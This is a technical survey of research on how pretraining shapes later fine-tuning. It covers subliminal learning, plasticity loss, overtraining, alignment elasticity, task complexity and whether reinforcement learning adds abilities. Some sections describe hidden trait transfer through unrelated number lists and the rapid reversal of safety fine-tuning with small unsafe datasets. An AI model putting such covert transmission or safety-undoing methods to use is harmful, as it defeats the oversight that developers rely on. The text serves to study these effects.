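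The student's gradients were almost perpendicular to the gradients for recognising digits, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed from each training step the small component that helped with digits, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, the level of guessing. It still matched the teacher's extra outputs, which it was trained on, as well as a student trained without this change.

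### How much the shared weights matter

In language models, the strength of subliminal learning depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. After full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time. With LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, it did so 87 per cent of the time at the most restrictive setting.

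Such results led *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) to attribute the effect to LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three open models, and none under plain gradient descent. However, Feng and colleagues later obtained transfer with full fine-tuning by using far more data, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained it with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together. Feng and colleagues also found that penalising weight changes strengthened transfer. This fits the gradient argument, which is most accurate near the shared weights, but they suggest instead that regularisation favours simpler solutions.

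Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the number lists carry meaningful associations in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. For instance, a model that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the original model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If transfer relied on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the trait, though the noise may also have made the models easier to influence.

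Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found some between models that differed in starting weights, data order, pretraining text, size or architecture. With number lists, this transfer was usually much weaker than when the teacher and student came from the same model. When both came from the same small Pythia model, 97 per cent of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When they came from models with different starting weights, trained on the same text in the same order, 16 per cent did. Among the students that passed this test, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

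Part of the signal may not depend on shared weights. Tang and colleagues made lists of random numbers that matched the teacher's lists only in how often each number appeared. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of number lists. Students that didn't share the teacher's weights learned the preference about as well as students that did. However, those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so they are less clearly unrelated to the trait than number lists are.

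The Pythia comparison with number lists is direct evidence against the strongest version of Betker's claim. Those models had the same architecture and were pretrained on the same data in the same order, but the effect of a later dataset depended on their random starting weights. The difference did not have to be visible before fine-tuning, because number lists that barely affect one model can make another name a particular animal as its favourite.

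## How the amount and timing of pretraining affect later change

Fine-tuning depends on the weights it starts from, so the length of pretraining may matter as well as its content. Longer pretraining could make a network harder to change, either because the network learns new material less well or because it learns the material but loses more of its old abilities.

### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed that it can decline severely. They trained one network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two new classes of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses. The tasks were about equally hard throughout. The network classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better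 than a linear model, and with some step sizes it did worse. The tests covered only the current task, so the decline was not caused by forgetting earlier ones.

Several faults can cause the decline. If a rectified linear unit's input is negative for every example, the unit outputs zero and its incoming weights get no gradient, so it stays dormant. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights get identical gradients, so they stay identical. Large weights can also slow learning. *SingularClip* (2026) points out that normalisation layers, which rescale activations, make the output of some parts of a network independent of the size of their weights. If those weights grow tenfold, their gradient shrinks to a tenth, so the relative change from a step of plain gradient descent shrinks to a hundredth.

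Dohare and colleagues kept networks plastic by penalising large weights, and did better with a method they call continual backpropagation. The method scores each hidden unit by the size of its activation times the size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent inputs. Every few hundred steps, it gives one of the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the output until training changes those outgoing weights.

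Researchers disagree about other remedies. Normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse in Dohare and colleagues' experiments. However, *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) cites work in which layer normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights was highly effective. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) found that normalisation helps keep a network's features diverse but cannot separate units that are already exact copies. The symptoms of plasticity loss are also unreliable. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), a method designed to revive dormant units left 62 per cent of units dormant, compared with 50 per cent under ordinary training.

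Ordinary pretraining doesn't involve thousands of sudden task changes, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, therefore looked for plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding token embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

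The smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese almost immediately. Larger models first improved and later declined, though the changes were small: the largest model's improvement was only a little over 1.5 per cent. The turning point roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks of training. This gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion weights and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Meta trained the slightly larger Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, so the formula would put it past its turning point. However, that estimate extends the curve to models more than twenty times as large as any in the experiment.

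The decline also appeared in three small models that saw all eight languages mixed together throughout training, so it does not require sudden changes of task. Neither weight size nor dormancy explained it. In one model, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while learning got worse.

### Overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case in which more pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse. They took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each on instruction data using its best step size.

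The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on several standard benchmarks. This put it level with models pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-weight version showed no such drop with up to 3 trillion tokens, which is consistent with the formula for plasticity loss.

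Springer and colleagues attribute the drop to models becoming more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. They pretrained small models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed step size. Eventually, the extra damage outweighed the improvement in the base model.

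Overtraining does not make a model rigid, because a weight change of a given size affects an overtrained model's old abilities more than those of a model with less pretraining. A smaller step size limits the damage, but may be too small for the model to learn the new task well.

Springer and colleagues also worked out why sensitivity grows in a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest features of its data first. A feature of strength σ that the network has not yet learned adds σ² to its loss. Learning the feature removes that error, but it also creates larger weights for noise to act on. With noise, learning the feature changes the expected loss by

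(2dγ² − σ)·σ,

where d is the number of input dimensions and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, three features of decreasing strength have these effects:

| Strength of the feature | Change in loss without noise | Change in loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −9 | −7.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.06 |

The last feature makes the base model slightly better but the disturbed model slightly worse. Pretraining long enough to learn such weak features eventually does more harm than good if a large enough disturbance follows.

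### Pretraining length or the learning rate

Springer and colleagues acknowledge a confounding factor in the OLMo-1B comparison. Engineers usually reduce the learning rate, or step size, during pretraining, so later checkpoints have seen more tokens and also trained at a lower rate.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the lower learning rate is the main cause. Training can settle in a sharp region of the loss only when its steps are small, and in such a region a small change to the weights makes the fit much worse. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B are useful tests because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and reduced it near the end. The estimated sharpness of both models stayed flat and then rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, the damage from fine-tuning rose at the same point.

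Rofin and colleagues say that this evidence does not prove causation. Pretraining length may matter too. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, and models with more pretraining were still more sensitive. But longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of pretraining length from that of the learning rate.

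Sharpness is useful for predicting how much a model will forget. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning as

½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. Doubling the curvature doubles the forgetting, and doubling the distance quadruples it. The approximation holds only for small movements.

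Watts and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the overtraining paper, again found that sensitivity grew with pretraining. They then pretrained models with a method that favours flat regions of the loss landscape. With this method, a 60-million-weight model's pretraining loss rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5 when it learned code to the same standard. Reducing the learning rate over only the last 5 per cent of pretraining also gave a better balance between learning and forgetting, although reducing it over the last 20 per cent gave the best base model. Training OLMo-2-1B with the flat-region method for a final 50 billion tokens cut its forgetting after mathematics training by 31 per cent.

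Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, also found that the best base model did not become the best fine-tuned model. They pretrained OLMo-2-1B on 140 tokens per parameter with several values of weight decay. A value of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

The damage associated with overtraining depends on how fine-tuning begins as well as on the checkpoint. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) returned to the OLMo-1B checkpoints and replaced the sudden switch to instruction data with a gradual one. They minimised (1 − α) times the pretraining loss plus α times the fine-tuning loss, and raised α from 0 to 1 at the start of fine-tuning. This reduced the damage.

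Long pretraining can still be worthwhile. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) compared models with fewer than a billion weights, giving each the same computing budget for pretraining and the same budget for answering questions. After fine-tuning on science questions, a 149-million-weight model with very long pretraining solved 56 per cent, and a 901-million-weight model with much shorter pretraining solved 29 per cent. The smaller model needed less computation per attempt, so it could make about six times as many attempts at each question. This comparison supports training a small model for longer on a fixed budget, but it does not show that extra pretraining makes the same model easier to fine-tune.

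### Elasticity

Later training may also undo a change that succeeded at first. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) claims that language models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when trained further.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. A token with a predicted probability of one quarter takes two bits to encode, so a model with a lower loss can store its training text in fewer bits. A model with limited capacity that must compress two datasets together saves more bits overall by fitting the larger one well. Ji and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the data are distributed, that adding a small third dataset worsens compression of the smaller of the first two much faster than compression of the larger. The ratio between the two rates is proportional to the ratio between the two datasets' sizes.

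They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less. A model with one adjustable number, x, illustrates the idea simply. Suppose 999 pretraining examples have the target 0 and one alignment example has the target 1. The total squared error is lowest when x is 0.001, which almost matches the pretraining target but is 0.999 away from the alignment target.

But this calculation assumes that the model trains on both datasets together. If gradient descent first fits the 999 examples and then trains only on the last one, x ends at 1, however large the first dataset was. Real fine-tuning is much closer to this sequential training. So the theorem doesn't establish that dataset size alone makes fine-tuned models revert, and the claim depends mostly on the experiments.

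In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, by between 0.0002 and about 0.1. However, loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict. The experiment also measured movement towards an early stage of fine-tuning, not towards the base model.

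A second experiment tested how easily fine-tuning could be reversed. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper for larger models when comparing Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and for more heavily pretrained ones when comparing TinyLlama checkpoints at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

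This is good evidence that a small dataset can quickly reverse a larger amount of fine-tuning. It's weaker evidence that pretraining makes the model return to its old behaviour, because the unsafe examples directly taught that behaviour. A model that starts with a higher safety score can also lose more points. The TinyLlama result could equally come from the model growing more sensitive, so that further training of any kind would change it faster. Training the safe models on unrelated, harmless text would be a better test, because that text would contain no examples of the old behaviour.

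### Adding the target data during pretraining

Developers usually save specialised data for fine-tuning. Researchers instead mixed such data into the pretraining of a one-billion-weight OLMo model, then fine-tuned the model on the same data. They used three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering written music, mathematical proofs and chemistry. Each made up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the 200 billion pretraining tokens. At 5 per cent, each specialised text appeared about 33 times during pretraining.

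Mixing the data in early gave better results after fine-tuning in all three fields:

| Field | Reduction in final test loss | Reduction in pretraining tokens needed to match the usual method | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

A model that had proofs mixed into its pretraining data did better on proofs than a model three times its size that saw them only in fine-tuning. Early mixing reduced loss modestly, but it raised accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 6 percentage points. The models also kept more of their general knowledge after fine-tuning.

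The benefit was largest when the ordinary pretraining data contained little text similar to the target data. In a separate English-to-Japanese translation test, reducing the share of Japanese in the other pretraining text from 10 to 0.1 per cent raised the benefit from about 2 to 5 per cent. The benefit also grew with model size.

Early mixing can fail if the specialised dataset is too small. With 30 million tokens of music and a long pretraining run, the same pieces recurred so often that the model began to memorise them. Adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better, but with 3 million tokens of music, even that caused too much memorisation. The best proportion of specialised data fell as pretraining got longer, from 10 per cent in runs of under 30 billion tokens to 2 per cent in the longest runs.

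The researchers fitted a formula to the benefit of fine-tuning itself:

loss before fine-tuning − best loss after it = a·T^b + c.

Both losses are measured on unseen specialised text, T is the length of pretraining, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the runs. If a is positive and b is negative, the benefit shrinks towards c as pretraining gets longer. For example, with a = 1, b = −0.5 and c = 0.1, it falls from 0.20 at T = 100 to 0.15 at T = 400. A shrinking benefit would not by itself show that the network had become harder to change, because a model that already predicts music well has less left to learn.

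They combined this formula with one for the loss during pretraining, which adds a falling training loss to a growing gap between training and test loss. From runs of up to 120 billion tokens, they correctly predicted that a 2 per cent share of music would overtake a 5 per cent share at around 280 billion tokens.

### Why the same data act differently early and late

When music makes up 2 per cent of a pretraining batch, weight changes that only help to memorise particular pieces tend to worsen predictions on the other text, so training partly reverses them. Fine-tuning on music alone lacks this check on memorisation. The model that had already been trained on the music 33 times overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model that had not been trained on it before.

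Early exposure also leaves less for fine-tuning to change. Under Watts and colleagues' approximation, a model forgets a quarter as much if its weights move half as far in the same direction.

Mixing general text into fine-tuning, a method called replay, should provide some of the same protection, and it did slow overfitting in the music experiments. But even with 20 per cent general text, models that first saw the music in fine-tuning did worse than models that had seen it throughout pretraining. One possible reason is that early data influence which features the network builds, and the network then learns from later data mostly by using features it already has. The experiments measured losses and test scores, not features, so they neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

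## How little information it takes to adapt a pretrained model

Turning a base model into a useful assistant can take very little further training. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote 200 by hand.

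Human judges compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4 and 58 per cent against Google's Bard. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better responses improved the answers, but adding more examples alone did little.

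Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found further support by comparing base models with their aligned versions token by token. The two versions behaved almost identically at most positions, and most of the differences were in stylistic words. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a single early token, such as "Sorry" instead of "Sure", can determine the rest of an answer.

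### Objections to the hypothesis

Critics complain that "knowledge", "abilities" and "formats" have no clear definition here. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, researchers can disagree about whether it has the ability.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, also objected that LIMA's tests mostly measured chatbot style. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 per cent of new problems and the GSM8K version 46.5 per cent. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the LIMA version 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24 per cent.

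In one study, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of training examples and b is a constant for each model and task. With b = 5, for example, doubling the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.15. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall with 1,000 examples and with the full training set of 7,500.

These results show that a thousand examples are not always enough, but pretraining may still supply the ability. The extra examples could either teach a model new reasoning or make it use its existing reasoning more reliably, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities.

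### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues replaced the vague terms with a measurement in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task T by its inputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P ≥ δ }.

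The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), has the same definition, except that the program may also use a model's weights θ, which do not count towards the program's length. A program that solves grade-school maths problems without a model would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret ordinary English. If it could use a good language model's weights, it might need only a few lines. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks have high complexity but low conditional complexity.

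A short program can be evidence about what a model's weights contain. Suppose a company gives 1,000 customers random six-digit codes. The list holds about 20,000 bits (1,000 × log₂ 1,000,000). If a 4,000-bit program could use a model to output every customer's code correctly, the weights would already have to contain most of the list.

### Turning data, adapters and prompts into programs

No general method can find the shortest program, so the team built programs in three ways and measured their length. Each program is a Python script plus a file, and its length excludes standard software libraries.

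- **Data:** The file holds training examples, and the script fine-tunes the model on them before it answers any questions. The model also serves to compress the examples, since tokens it predicts well take fewer bits. A worked problem of 150 tokens takes about 4,800 bits as plain text, but only 150 if the model gives every token a probability of one half.
- **Adapters:** The file holds a trained LoRA adapter. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. The smallest LoRA addition to it is one column times one row, which is 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each.
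- **Prompts:** The file holds a compressed prompt with worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. The script puts this in front of each question and leaves the weights alone.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues mostly used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before midtraining. Without adaptation, their three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 per cent. The script for running an unadapted model takes 2,952 of those bits, so the adaptation added only about 1,400. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic and English, but plenty to show it what kind of answer to give.

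Further gains required much longer programs. Reaching 78.4 per cent took about 1.2 million bits, and programs much longer than that did not do substantially better. Prompts generally gave the best short programs, training examples the best medium-length ones and adapters the best long ones. These results partly reconcile the two sides, since a few hundred bytes can bring out most of an ability even when the last few points need much more data.

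The measure also changes what counts as superficial. Chen, Perin and colleagues' *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted an ability as superficial only if a model had it after training its output layer alone, and concluded that mathematical reasoning requires more. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate. A change deeper in the network can be simpler to describe than a change to the output layer, and can work better.

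### Upper bounds and the effect of post-training

Every measured length is an upper bound on the task's complexity. A working program of 4,358 bits proves that the complexity is no higher than that, but a shorter program may exist. Measured lengths can therefore establish that a task's complexity is low, but not that it is high.

For example, the accuracy of SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, stopped improving on GSM8K only when programs reached about 50 billion bits. That is roughly the size of its weights at 16 bits each, so the program presumably contains a fine-tuned copy of the whole model. A program containing the compressed training data, about 30 million bits, could in principle repeat the fine-tuning and produce the same copy. A task's complexity when the program is given no pretrained weights is even harder to estimate, so the claim that these tasks are complex to begin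 with is plausible but has not been confirmed by measurement.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits barely changed the score. They conclude that pretraining makes a high score possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

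However, both models they compared were post-trained on data that included GSM8K's own training data. The post-trained weights may already hold information about the task that a program for the base model has to supply, so part of the saving could come from moving that information from the program into the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and added a translation task and a sentence-inference task to separate the effects. Even with these tasks, a shorter program doesn't show whether post-training brought out an old ability or taught a new one, because either would shorten it.

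### Small changes to the weights

LoRA also makes it seem that little needs to change, since its adapters usually contain less than one per cent as many numbers as the model. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites an extreme case in which Morris and colleagues taught mathematical reasoning tasks by training only 13 numbers. Other researchers have compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight with little loss. For a model with three billion weights, that is still three billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed GSM8K training data.

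A change that takes little information to describe can still alter the learned function greatly. One extra line of code could reverse the sign of a model's final scores, making the least likely token the most likely in every context. Program length also does not measure the computation needed to find the program. Thirteen numbers fit in a few dozen bytes, but choosing them requires training.

The layers that change most during fine-tuning are also a poor guide to where change is useful. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. In the largest, the CKA similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the end. The last layers changed most, but changing only the middle layers helped more than changing all of them. A 7-billion-weight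 model scored 37.5 per cent on GSM8K with LoRA on the middle layers only, against 28 per cent with LoRA on every layer.

### Random changes that help

Gan and Isola went further and dispensed with training steps altogether. They added random Gaussian noise to all of a model's weights and measured how often its score on a task improved. They call this the solution density:

density(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

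where s is the score, ε is the noise and m is the improvement required. In the main measurements the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001.

In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, the share of noisy copies that matched or beat the original rose with model size. On GSM8K, it rose from 0 per cent of 500 copies for the smallest model to 64 per cent for the largest. Noise with no real effect would match or beat the original about half the time by chance. The share that gained at least five points also rose with size, which is stronger evidence of improvement. Most of the improved copies got better at one task and worse at others.

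In a toy experiment, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves and then added noise to its weights. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, some noisy copies continued a given straight line much better than the original did. Without pretraining, no copy came close. After training on straight lines alone, the original was already nearly perfect. Varied pretraining data seems to be why small changes to a network's weights can make it specialize in different tasks.

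Their method for using these specialists, RandOpt, has four steps:

1. Generate 5,000 random noise vectors at several scales.
2. Add each one to the original weights and score the resulting model on 200 training problems.
3. Keep the 50 best models.
4. Put each new question to all 50 and take the most common answer.

A random-number generator can recreate each noise vector from its seed, so identifying the 50 winners among 5,000 takes only about 400 bits. In terms of task complexity, this adds very little to the length of a program, although finding the winners requires checking a million answers.

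Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with several standard methods, giving each the same computing budget for training. These included GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and evolution strategies (ES), which repeatedly adjust the weights according to how well random variations score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the comparisons, including on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

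| Model and task | Unchanged | Unchanged, majority vote | GRPO | ES | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B base, GSM8K | 78.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B base, programming | 29.1 | 39.1 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Countdown | 10.8 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |

RandOpt did well on most tasks, but it was far behind on programming with the Olmo base model. RandOpt also had the advantage of 50 answers per question, while GRPO and ES had one. With voting, ES reached 87.9 per cent in the first row, slightly ahead of RandOpt. When Gan and Isola trained a single model on the 50 models' answers, it scored 84.3 per cent, about a point above GRPO. GRPO's failure to improve Llama at Countdown probably reflects its settings more than the limits of reinforcement learning.

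Much of the gain came from formatting. The GSM8K checker looked for the answer after a particular marker and could mark a correct answer wrong if it appeared elsewhere. In a breakdown for Qwen2.5 3B, RandOpt reached 86.7 per cent. Of the improvement, 19.0 points, or about three fifths, came from questions the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. These figures imply a starting score of about 55 per cent, well below the 79.8 in the table, so the two comparisons seem to have scored the original model differently. Some of the 12.3 points must come from voting, which also helps the unchanged model.

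The Qwen and Llama models had already been through post-training, so only the Olmo base results are direct evidence of what pretraining provides. RandOpt achieved almost nothing on untrained networks and did not improve a small GPT-2 model. Its gains also levelled off as the models got larger and the number of guesses increased. Gan and Isola leave open whether random changes could ever give a model a dramatically new skill.

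### Whether post-training can supply a missing ability

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 hard questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, although around half of the answers in the training data were wrong. Yang argues that the reasoning ability must already have been in the weights, and that no post-training, however long, can "elicit" an ability that pretraining did not supply.

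The experiment supports the first part of this argument fairly well, since so few examples, half of them with wrong answers, can hardly have taught the model mathematics. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already had a good deal of post-training, so pretraining alone does not explain the result. Fine-tuning could also achieve more than it did with 1,000 examples. In Yang's comparison, a model fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning examples scored 72.6 per cent on the same competition.

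The claim that post-training can only elicit abilities a model already has is either true by definition or false. If "elicit" means bringing out something already present, the claim is true by definition, but training might still teach what is absent. If the claim means that later training cannot add abilities, no mechanism supports it. Gradient descent works the same way after pretraining as during it, and a developer could train a finished base model on a trillion tokens of a language it had never seen. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did this on a small scale when they taught Vietnamese to models trained on eight other languages.

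Yang's dissertation contains further evidence against the strong claim. Yang took 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, and had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about how the people, places and ideas in them were related. Yang then continued training Llama 3 8B on this text. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the works, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent. Training on the original works alone lowered its accuracy. Accuracy still rose steadily when a model about as capable as Llama 3 8B wrote the new text, so the gain did not depend on GPT-4's superior knowledge.

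Yang treats this as the model learning new knowledge within its existing capabilities. With knowledge and capabilities separated this way, a narrower claim about skills such as reasoning can still hold, but the superficial alignment hypothesis, as Zhou and colleagues stated it, also covers knowledge.

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in a strict sense it can produce any of them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore defines a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. An answer that turns up once in a hundred samples is accessible, but not one that turns up once in a trillion. Post-training elicits an ability if it makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and creates one if it makes previously inaccessible behaviour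 accessible.

By this definition, supervised fine-tuning can create abilities even though it only imitates examples, because people or stronger models can write examples that the model would almost never produce itself. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model usually writes its own training examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a little supervised fine-tuning was enough to teach the base model OLMo-2-1B the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. We can't tell from the improvement alone whether the better reasoning was already accessible.

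## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning usually makes language models better at mathematics and programming. Some researchers think it teaches them to solve problems that the base model could not. Others think it only makes them more reliable at problems the base model could already solve sometimes. If the second view is right, pretraining limits which problems the finished model can solve.

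### Learning from checked answers

The dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against tests. GRPO, the usual algorithm in these studies, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
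3. The training software gives each answer an advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation.
4. The software changes the weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

If two of the eight answers are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The software adds a tiny number to s to avoid dividing by zero.) A model with one chance in a thousand of solving a problem on each try would get a group with at least one right answer less than 1 per cent of the time.

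*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes an answer as a series of token choices. When only the final answer counts, there is a single reward, given after the last token. It can't be traced to particular choices, so training raises or lowers the probability of all the answer's tokens together. Over many groups of answers, choices that appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones become more likely.

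The algorithm can therefore only reinforce answers that the model sometimes samples. But the same weights produce the answers to every problem, so rewards on easy problems can improve the model's answers to harder ones that it has never solved. The model may then start to receive rewards on those problems too.

### How many samples count as an ability

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer has an independent chance p of being right, then

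pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5 per cent chance of answering correctly on each sample has a 96 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in 64 samples (pass@64). If the chance per sample is one in a million, pass@1,000 is only about 0.1 per cent, and the model needs about 693,000 samples for an even chance of success. The model can produce the right answer in both cases, so whether an ability was "already latent" depends on how many samples the researcher allows. AI systems have proved open conjectures, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), so "latent" cannot mean that the answer was in the training data. However, these proofs do not show what reinforcement learning contributed.

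A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a model fails all 128 attempts, its true chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

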